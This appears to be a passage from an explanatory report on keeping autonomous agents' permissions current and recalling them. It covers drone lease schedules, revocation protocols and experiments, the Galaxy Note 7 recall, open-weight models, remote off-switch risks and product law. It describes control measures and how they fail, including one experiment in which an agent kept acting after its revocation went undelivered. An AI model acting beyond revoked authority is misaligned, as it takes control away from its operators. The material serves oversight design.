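| Landing, avoiding obstacles, listening for the operator | very high | low | rarely | none |

On day 6 without contact, the drone starts to avoid the village. On day 26 it stops crossing neighbours' land, and after day 100 it stays in its box with its receiver on. Before every flight, it checks the planned landing time against the schedule. As with the lease, the interlock has to enforce the schedule. A new signed statement from the operator restores all the actions at once.

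If the drone's check can't determine the map's age, the drone keeps only the actions in the last row. If somebody loads an invalid map, the drone should reject it and keep using the last valid one and that map's age. Otherwise anyone could ground the drone by giving it a bad file.

### What each answer costs

The next table compares this schedule with continuing all flights however old the rules get, and with stopping all flights once the rules are 30 days old. Each total is the expected cost of wrong flights plus that of missed work, based on the figures above. In the last row, the schedule is the same but the rules change a tenth as often.

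| Time without contact | Carry on | Stop at 30 days | Staged schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $350 | $350 | $300 |
| 100 days | $32,900 | $15,000 | $11,200 |
| 365 days | $377,000 | $60,000 | $56,200 |
| 100 days, rules change a tenth as often | $3,500 | $12,200 | $6,200 |

For short outages the choice hardly matters. Over 100 days the schedule costs about a quarter less than a single limit, because the drone gives up the village early and inspects the pipe for longer. If the rules rarely change, carrying on is the cheapest of the three. An operator therefore has to estimate how often each rule changes, and past versions of the rule file are a good place to start.

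The model's estimate of the harm from carrying on for a year is probably too high. In the model, a wrong flight does the same harm every day and nobody intervenes, but villagers would probably complain long before the year was over. The estimate is too low if the same event cuts the link and changes the rules, as in the wildfire, or if an intruder is flying the drone. The maximum ages should be shorter in those cases. The figures for stopping are based on the drone landing safely first.

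After a year, the schedule costs only about 6 per cent less than the single limit, because by then missed inspections account for most of the cost of both. Once all flights have stopped, each further day costs $170, so a $5,000 visit by a technician with a new map would pay for itself in about 30 days.

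## Can an agent in the field be recalled in an emergency?

The staged schedule lets the pipeline drone keep some of its permissions for weeks after its link fails. That is too long if the operator learns that an intruder controls the drone, or that its model has a fault that could injure somebody. The operator then wants to stop the drone the same day, and perhaps every other drone of the same type.

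### Four ways to recall an agent

The operator can cut the drone off from outside services, for example by having the shared charging station reject its certificate. It can disable the drone remotely, with a signed command that makes the interlock keep the motors off. It can send a technician to collect the drone. Or it can ask people and companies outside its control to refuse the drone, for example by asking a neighbouring site not to let it land.

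| Method | Who has to receive the message | If the drone is offline | What the drone can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off outside services | Each service | Works at every service that gets the notice | Fly and take pictures until it needs a service |
| Disable remotely | The drone | Fails until the drone reconnects | Nothing, if its interlock obeys |
| Retrieve physically | The technician | Works if somebody can find and reach the drone | Nothing, once the technician has it |
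| Ask others to refuse it | Each of those people or companies | Works where they can recognise the drone | Anything that needs no help from them |

Only the remote command has to reach the drone itself. The other methods can work while the drone is offline because the message goes to another recipient, but that recipient isn't always easier to reach. For example, the charging station may use the same radio mast as the drone, so one failure can cut off both.

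Refusing service stops a drone only if it needs the service. A drone that recharges at a shared station every day will run out of power soon after the station starts refusing it, even if no command reaches it. A drone that charges from a solar panel on its own box can keep flying. An operator who wants to recall offline drones therefore has a reason to make them depend on something the operator can withhold, but healthy drones will also stop if that supply fails.

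A technician can disconnect the battery of a drone that is in its box. If an intruder has flown the drone somewhere else, the operator may know only its last reported position.

### Why stopping an agent need not stop its work

Suppose the drone finds a leak on Monday and books a contractor's robot to dig up the pipe on Wednesday. On Tuesday the operator discovers that an intruder controls the drone and stops the drone. The digging job is already in the contractor's queue and will start on Wednesday unless somebody cancels it there.

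*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other things that can outlast an agent, including scheduled jobs, reservations and permissions it has passed to other agents. A scheduled job may stay in the queue even after an operator has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the agent's credential and seen its program end.

Their paper, from September 2026, defines a stricter goal called root-scoped quiescence. The "root" here is the original grant of authority, not a signing key. The goal is reached when nothing new can take effect on the strength of that grant. The protocol works like this:

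1. The operator's ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue or pass on new permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the hand-offs already under way between them.
2. Each service puts up a barrier at the last point where it can still refuse an action, such as just before the contractor's system sends out the robot. From then on it refuses anything that relies on the retired grant.
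3. Each service reports what it accepted before its barrier went up, and what happened to it.
4. A separate program matches every hand-off with a receipt. Otherwise two services could both report empty queues while a job was travelling between them.
5. The program gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that it has accounted for everything, "not quiescent" that it knows of something still live, and "indeterminate" that evidence is missing or contradictory.

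A month of silence from the drone doesn't prove that it has stopped, and waiting longer can't change its status from "indeterminate" to "quiescent". If the device that enforces a permission's expiry has a trustworthy clock, the expiry can count as evidence that activity has stopped, but only the activity which that permission covered. The digging job therefore needs its own end date or a barrier at the contractor.

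Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on a local system, with no outside services. In some cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the order to stop arrived. When they only cancelled the job, the action still went through in both tests, even though the worker had confirmed the cancellation. Retiring the grant without putting up a barrier also failed in the one test they ran. When they retired the grant and put up a barrier, the system refused the action in both tests. It also refused the action after a restart and when a second program held an outdated copy of the ledger.

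All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checking program confirmed these results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. This is good evidence that the software follows its design, but the "actions" were harmless entries in a file, so the tests don't show whether real contractors would install the barriers or report honestly. Even a valid "quiescent" verdict does not cover physical effects, so a robot that started digging before the barrier went up might still be digging.

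A larger experiment supports the need for barriers. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test on 16 cloud servers. Eight were gateways, which check an agent's permission before passing its requests to a tool. Two receivers each had to forward revocations to four gateways. When the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, that receiver still confirmed and stored the revocation, but its gateways kept accepting requests, and 112 of 225 took effect.

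The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of servers because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to the blocked half. It shows that a revocation may be confirmed and stored without having stopped anything, but not how often such failures happen in practice.

In another test, an agent chose its own actions in ten tasks, each run twice. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more requests, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 344 more requests, of which 145 changed a file or database.

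### Withdrawing one permission without cancelling others

In an emergency, an operator may need to withdraw only one of several permissions. Suppose a ground robot at the pipeline takes orders from both the drone and the control room, and the operator wants to stop the drone from directing it. If the system also cancels every permission that depends on the withdrawn one, the ground robot stops even though the control room still authorises it. If the system searches only the operator's own records, it may miss a contractor's robot that got its authority from the drone through the ground robot.

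Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for who should lose authority. Let G be the network of permissions, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that can trace an unbroken chain of permissions back to a trusted source. If the operator withdraws permission e, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) − reach(G without e).

The ground robot can trace a chain through the control room, so it is in both sets and keeps working. If its only chain ran through the drone, it would lose its authority, and so would any robot that depended on it, whichever company owned that robot.

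Withdrawing several permissions at once, as an operator is most likely to do in an emergency, needs more care. The drone and the control room each have permission to direct the ground robot, and the robot keeps running if either permission remains. A program that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results will leave the robot running even when both permissions are gone. In random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the 39,991 combinations tested.

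The researchers also recorded programs built with LangGraph, a toolkit for combining AI agents. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had a second source of authority, their rule always kept the agent working, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn permission always stopped it. This result is less impressive than it sounds because it follows almost directly from the rule's definition, and the 320 cases come from only 25 combinations of program and input, each repeated 20 times.

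VERA leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems. A service can check VERA's signed proofs without contacting a central server, but only for revocations that have reached it. The rule also assumes one valid chain is enough, so it would have to change for a robot that requires two approvals. If an intruder controls the drone, the operator should withdraw every permission the drone holds or has passed on, not just one link.

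### The last Galaxy Note 7 phones

Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7 shows how hard it can be to reach the last devices, even when nearly all of them are online. The phone went on sale that August, and some of its batteries caught fire. Samsung first offered replacements, but some of those caught fire too, so it ended production and recalled all the phones.

The table gives the return rates at four points. The first comes from Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). Samsung published the November and December figures. The last comes from *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017), by the head of the US consumer safety regulator.

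| Date | Phones returned | Measure announced around then |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | over 60% in the US and South Korea | Exchange or refund |
| November 2016 | nearly 85% in the US | Update that limits charging to 60% and shows constant reminders |
| 9 December 2016 | more than 93% in the US | Update that stops the phone from charging |
| 24 January 2017 | 97% in the US | Verizon redirects most calls |

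The September figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it dates from before the recall of the replacement phones.

Other organisations also restricted the phone. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Bans All Samsung Galaxy Note7 Phones from Airplanes* (2016) announced on 14 October that the phone would be banned from aircraft. New Zealand's mobile networks agreed to block it from 18 November, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry*. But the blocked phones still worked offline and on wifi, as The Next Web's *Samsung blocks Galaxy Note 7 from New Zealand mobile networks* (2016) pointed out, and their batteries were just as dangerous.

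Verizon, the largest US mobile network, at first refused to send out the update that stopped charging. Fortune (2016) quoted Verizon's concern about "the added risk this could pose" to people with no other phone. Android Authority reported that the other networks scheduled the update for different days between 27 December and 8 January.

Verizon later sent it too, but thousands of its customers somehow avoided it, according to *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017). The company then decided to redirect all their outgoing calls to customer service, except calls to 911. Verizon could do this in its own network, without changing anything on the phones.

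The return rate rose after each measure, but nobody can tell how much each one contributed, because owners were also getting refunds and repeated messages and seeing a great deal of news coverage. Kaye contrasted the 97 per cent with the "dangerously low" response to many other recalls. Samsung's *Our safety promise* puts worldwide returns at just over 96 per cent of three million phones, which still leaves up to 120,000 unreturned.

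The phone's owners had to charge it every day and mostly used it on networks that could identify them. A lost robot may neither be charged by its owner nor connect to such a network, so 97 per cent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for an emergency recall of robots.

### Copies of an openly released model

A company that publishes a model's weights can't count the copies the way a phone maker can count the phones it has sold, because anyone can download the file and copy it again without telling the company. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that nobody can roll back all existing copies once the weights are public.

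The weights are numbers and contain no program that could check a lease or respond to a stop command. The software that runs the model could do both, but a user can run the same weights with different software. The company can remove its own download page and publish a better version, but neither step affects the copies people already have.

Asking others to refuse the model works only partly. A hosting service can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. People also routinely retrain and compress open models, so even honest users may have versions whose fingerprints aren't on any list.

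A maker can still recall a robot that runs an open model, as long as the robot's own interlock and update system work. For instance, if the pipeline drone runs Google's open Gemma model, the operator can send the drone a signed command to stop using the model or replace it. The recall affects only the operator's drones, not copies of Gemma on other people's drones.

### The case against a remote off-switch

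A command that can stop every drone in an emergency can also stop every healthy drone if somebody steals the signing key or makes a mistake. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objected on these grounds to proposals for remote off-switches in the company's chips, calling them "a gift to hackers" and noting that the chips also run in medical scanners and traffic systems. It compares a built-in switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake.

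NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, since restrictions on its chips could cost it sales. Part of the argument is about switches that work without the user's knowledge, and that part applies less to an off-switch the owner knows about and controls. NVIDIA accepts optional software of that kind, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone. Its objection about a single point of failure applies even to a switch that everyone knows about. The pipeline drone is owned and operated by the same company, but a home robot is a harder case because its maker might want to stop it against the owner's wishes.

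In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. Inverters convert a solar panel's output for use in the home. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said it had not controlled the devices remotely. It said that its inverters regularly check whether their use is authorised, and that these models lacked the certification required for sale in the country. Deye also said that only a few inverters were affected, all of them in the United States.

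BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* instead reports that Deye carried out the shutdown and that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. The two accounts disagree about whether a person gave the order, but in both, owners lost their solar power because of a dispute over where a company's products could be sold. If BornCity is right about the offline inverters, the shutdown missed the devices that would be hardest to reach in an emergency recall.

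An outsider might use the same connections. In 2024 Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* described flaws in two platforms for managing solar installations, one of them Deye's. The affected systems handled about 195 gigawatts, or a fifth of the world's solar output, though an attacker could not necessarily have switched all of it off at once.

Such worries have already influenced policy. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters and advanced robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists remote disruption among the reasons given for including robots. The listing bans only new models, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. Retailers may still import and sell models the FCC has already authorised, and people may keep using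 the devices they own, so the ban does not recall any devices.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws that let a stranger within Bluetooth range take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. One hacked robot might also pass the attack to another nearby, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme tested this on only two robots. Unitree fixed its cloud service in July and released new firmware in September, but Laflamme had not checked the new firmware.

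The same article describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's internal wifi network could send it commands, including the emergency stop, and no fix had been reported. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator. An attacker could therefore trigger an emergency stop against the owner's wishes, or prevent the owner from using it in an emergency.

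A central system can do damage even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not run long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. A faulty stop command could likewise leave a fleet of drones unable to download a correction, with no technician nearby to repair them.

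### What would make it safer?

One safeguard is to require several people to sign a stop command before a drone accepts it. Suppose each of three signatories has a 1 per cent chance of having their key stolen in a given year, and each is unreachable 5 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Signatures required | Thief gets enough keys in a year | Operator cannot send the command when needed |
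|---|---|---|
| One signatory only | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to authorize an emergency stop is more dependable than relying on one person and protects better against key theft. Requiring all three gives more protection against theft but makes the stop much less dependable. If the three keep their keys in the same office, however, one burglary or power cut could affect them all.

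ICANN's experience is evidence that such an arrangement can work. It needs at least three of seven keyholders at a site to use the root key of the Domain Name System, and it has replaced that key twice. But ICANN plans the keyholders' meetings well in advance, so they don't show how quickly a group could approve an emergency stop. Requiring several signatures would not have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, since honest employees can all approve a faulty file. The requirement would protect an owner against the maker only if somebody outside the company held one of the required keys.

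Staged release limits the damage from honest mistakes. The operator sends an update to a few devices, checks that they still work, and then sends it to the rest. CrowdStrike already released its main software this way, and after the failure it began doing the same for this type of file. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. This is a strong argument for staging, but that fault appeared immediately, and one that took a month to appear would pass the first stage.

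An emergency leaves less time to act in stages. If an operator of 1,000 hijacked drones stops ten, waits an hour, stops another 100 and waits another hour, the intruder controls the other 890 for two hours. It is better to use stages beforehand, when installing and testing the software that obeys the stop command. In an emergency, the operator can then send every drone a short order that uses software already known to work.

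That order should do as little as possible. It might tell the drone to finish landing and refuse new flights, but not let the sender steer it, change its model or erase its logs. A thief who could send the order could then ground the fleet but not take it over. The order should name the drones it applies to and carry a number that each drone accepts only once, so that nobody can record it and resend it after the operator has lifted the stop.

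The Note 7 recall offers some evidence for narrow measures. Samsung limited charging before it stopped charging completely, and Verizon kept emergency calls available when it blocked other calls. Verizon's earlier refusal illustrates the danger of a recall that takes away somebody's only phone. No study has compared narrow commands with broader ones on robots, so the case for narrow commands rests mainly on the reasoning that a thief can misuse only the functions a command has.

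A fix to an outside service can make a command to the device unnecessary. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes Shark robot vacuums whose certificates were so broad that one vacuum could send commands to others. SharkNinja corrected this in its cloud service in July 2026, without owners having to install anything. This worked because the commands passed through that service, and it would not have stopped commands sent directly from one robot to another.

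A remote off-switch brings most of its risks to an offline drone but little of its benefit, because the code that obeys the stop command is on board and may contain flaws, while the command itself cannot arrive. A lease can expire without any contact, and a fault in the lease system also takes longer to ground drones. If the operator's renewal server breaks, a drone that has just renewed a fourteen-day lease can keep flying for two weeks while engineers repair the server, whereas a mistaken stop command grounds every connected drone at once.

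## Who must keep the rules current, and for how long?

Leases, updates and recalls all cost money, and a maker earns little from a robot it sold ten years ago. How long it keeps the robot's constraints current therefore depends partly on the law. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm from defective products. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the United Kingdom, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act covers consumer devices.

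Of the duties in the table, only the EU's reporting duty and the UK rules applied at the start of December 2026.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of attacks and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security updates during a support period | Products placed on the market from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation, including for harm from missing updates | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
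| AI Act | Correction or recall of faulty high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UK product-security rules | A published support period | Since April 2024 |

Older EU laws also give buyers of home robots some protection. Since 2022, the Sale of Goods Directive has required shops to ensure that consumers get the updates a product needs, for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has required makers to warn owners and correct or recall a consumer product when they learn it is dangerous. Neither law protects the company that bought the pipeline drone for its business.

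### How long makers must fix security flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. It excludes medical devices, cars (UN Regulation 156 covers their updates), marine equipment, products made only for defence, and aircraft with an EU aviation certificate. It would cover the pipeline drone unless the drone has such a certificate.

Makers must fix security flaws without delay, and normally free of charge, during a support period. They choose its length, but it must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the product will be in use for less time. *Regulating Smart Device Support Periods*, a 2025 survey, found that people expect most kinds of smart device to last longer than five years, and that most respondents expected updates throughout that time. A five-year period should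 therefore be unusual for a robot. Before paying, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

Each update has to stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. This helps devices that go offline for years. Suppose a maker puts a home robot on the market in January 2028 with eight years of support. The robot loses its connection in 2030, and its owner reconnects it in 2037. It can still download every fix released before support ended in January 2036, but the maker doesn't have to fix anything discovered after that. The rule covers update files but does not mention keys. If the robot's certificates have expired, it may not be able to install updates that are still available.

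Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically by default, and owners must be able to turn this off or postpone an update. The Act's introductory recitals, which explain its aims, make an exception for industrial equipment that an automatic update might disrupt. That exception could cover the pipeline drone, whose operator would then have to arrange each installation.

The Act requires makers to release and distribute fixes, but not to get them onto every device. A maker could comply even if a tenth of its robots never received a fix. If a product doesn't meet the security requirements, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it, but this duty also ends with the support period. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the support rules unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards.

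The Act defines security flaws as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A trick that makes the drone's agent ignore its height limit would probably count, since the recitals mention adversarial attacks on AI systems. A zone map that lacks a new airfield would not, because it is wrong even if nobody attacks the drone. Separate EU aviation rules make operators of low-risk drone flights responsible for loading current zone data. No such law makes anyone responsible for updating a home robot's rule about which rooms it may enter.

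### Attacks that makers already have to report

Since 11 September 2026, a maker has had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting in its products, and any severe security incident, such as malicious code in its update system. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the problem, the maker sends an early warning.
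2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and an initial assessment.
3. For an exploited flaw, it sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The maker submits all of these through a single website that went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A maker that fails to report can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

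Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty covers products already on the market. The Act does not tie the duty to the support period, so a maker apparently has to report an attack on a twelve-year-old robot even though it no longer has to fix the robot. A flaw that a researcher finds and demonstrates in good faith does not trigger the duty.

The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. The pipeline company could then send a technician to a drone that is out of contact. But a maker can only report attacks it knows about, and a hijacked drone out of radio range sends no evidence.

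### What buyers learn about support

Support periods can influence buyers only if shops display them. In *Missing, Present and Conflicting*, Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán (2026) analysed 34,187 product pages for cameras, printers, speakers, televisions and watches in European online shops. Dutch retailers stated an update period for 15 to 92 per cent of devices. Amazon's sites stated one for 0.4 per cent, even though every page had a field for it, and Temu never stated one.

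The Dutch consumer regulator has required large online shops to give this information since 2020. EU energy-labelling rules also require television makers to state it, and shops gave it more often for televisions than for other devices. Both results suggest that legal duties work, although the study compared shops at only one time and so cannot rule out other causes. It did not cover robots.

The information is also unreliable. Vetrivel and colleagues found different periods for the same model on shops' pages, makers' websites and the EU's product database, and shops often stated a shorter period than the maker did. The periods ranged from one to eight years, and the shortest would generally be illegal for new products from December 2027.

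UK law has required makers of consumer connected devices to publish a support period since April 2024, but sets no minimum length. A maker that promises one year of updates and provides them has complied, even if the device never receives them. The UK rules also require makers to publish a way to report security flaws. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that only 199 of 491 makers worldwide had one, but every maker sampled from three UK retailers did.

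The United States has no general federal law that requires makers of connected devices to provide updates or to state how long they will. Its voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, includes the support period. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, checked 184 devices and found that nearly 89 per cent of the makers' product pages did not state a support period.

Some US products have stricter rules. Carmakers must offer free recall repairs for up to fifteen years after a car's first sale, and makers of connected medical devices need a plan for security updates before they can sell them. For other products, each state's courts decide. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of state law, supports a duty to warn about dangers discovered after a sale if the seller can identify and reach users. It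 supports liability for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has started one voluntarily. A maker that can no longer identify or reach a robot's owner would therefore often owe very little.

### Correcting a faulty AI system

The AI Act's duty to correct covers more than security. A provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, must immediately correct the system, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements. It must also inform the organisations that use the system, and they must suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people.

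None of this applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The earlier date covers safety components in gas supply, so it might include the drone's leak detection if the pipeline carries gas. For flight control in many drones, and for driving systems in cars, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to transport law.

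The duty has no support period, so it can continue as long as a system is in use. But the Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to bring a system back, take it out of service or disable it. A provider that searches seriously for a lost robot and fails to find it may therefore have complied. Old rules trigger the duty only if they make the system break one of the Act's requirements.

### Who pays when an update is missing

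Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes Germany's new law, which covers apps and AI systems from that day. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

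The new directive treats missing updates like this:

1. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market.
2. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and the updates are within its control.
3. Updates are within its control if it has the ability to supply them, either itself or through another company.

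Suppose the drone injures a walker in an area that became restricted after the maker sold the drone. If the maker could have supplied a new map and did not, it cannot defend itself by showing that the old map was once correct. If it released a new map but the drone was out of range, its liability is less clear. The directive's recitals say that a maker should not be liable for a missing update that the owner did not install, because installation is beyond the maker's control. The same reasoning seems to protect a maker whose update cannot reach the device.

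The walker might still win by arguing that the drone was unsafe from the first day, because a maker that sells drones for remote places can expect long gaps in contact and should not let them keep flying on a map of any age. A maker that had built in a maximum map age would have a good answer to this. Software flaws also usually exist from the first day, even if nobody discovers them until years later. The maker would then have to show that nobody could have discovered the flaw while the product was within its control. No court has yet decided such a case under the new directive.

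If the injured person is the owner and ignored an update, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If the product was defective and someone else is injured, the owner's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes. Only individuals can claim, so the pipeline company could not use the directive to recover the cost of a damaged pipe.

Claims normally end ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. For the home robot from January 2028, security support ends in January 2036 and most claims end in January 2038. An owner who keeps the robot for fifteen years will have no security support and, in most cases, no claim during the last five. Between 2036 and 2038, the maker may still be liable for missing updates because it could supply them, even though the Cyber Resilience Act no longer requires it to. The maker could reply that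 a buyer who saw the end date in the shop was not entitled to expect updates after that date.

### When the maker has closed

Makers of connected devices disappear fairly often. Panesar and colleagues removed 35 of about 458 makers from their list in a year because they had stopped selling such devices or their product websites no longer worked. At that rate, about a third would be gone within five years, the shortest support period the Cyber Resilience Act normally allows. Some of these makers may still support their old products, so this is an upper estimate of how many stop sending updates.

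A maker that is closing and can no longer comply with the Act must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. It does not have to find another company to continue the updates. A maker may also close without giving this warning. Qardio, which made connected health monitors, stopped shipping products in late 2024, but according to customers' posts it kept taking orders until August 2025. It never explained its closure. The Act would probably not have covered Qardio's blood-pressure monitors, because they are medical devices.

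The Act's recitals suggest that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, so that others can fix later flaws. Source code alone isn't enough for a device that accepts only signed updates. While the device is still in contact, the maker must also hand over a signing key or send a last update that makes the device trust somebody else's key.

An injured person can claim from the importer if the maker was outside the EU. If everyone liable is bankrupt or gone, the Product Liability Directive allows member states to pay compensation from a special scheme, but does not require them to set one up.

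### Orders from an agent that has lost its authority

An operator can also owe money under agreements an agent makes after its permission is revoked. Suppose the pipeline drone has ordered digging work from the same contractor for two years, and the operator has always paid. On Tuesday the operator revokes the drone's permission to place orders. The operator can't reach the drone, but the drone can still radio the contractor's depot, and on Wednesday it orders another dig.

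In the law of agency, a principal is someone who authorises an agent to act for them. If the principal has led others to believe in the agent's authority, the agent's dealings with them can still bind the principal until they have notice that the authority has ended. In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), a shop owner had regularly paid for jewellery that his manager ordered. The manager left, ordered more in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because the supplier did not know that the manager had left.

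This law was made for people and companies, and courts do not generally treat a program as a legal agent. But an operator is unlikely to avoid liability for that reason. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. A court would probably treat the drone's order as the operator's own, and would still ask whether the contractor had reason to know of the revocation.

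Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a register that links each agent to an identified person or company. Contractors could look up an agent there before accepting its order, but only if they had a connection.

The operator can solve most of the problem on Tuesday by telephoning the contractor, without contacting the drone. It can also put an end date on the permission that the drone shows to contractors, since a contractor who accepts an order after that date can hardly claim to have relied on the permission. To cover revocations before the end date, the contract could require the contractor to check a revocation list no more than a day old before starting any expensive job. The end date matters most when the drone can deal with companies the operator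 doesn't know about, because the operator cannot telephone them.
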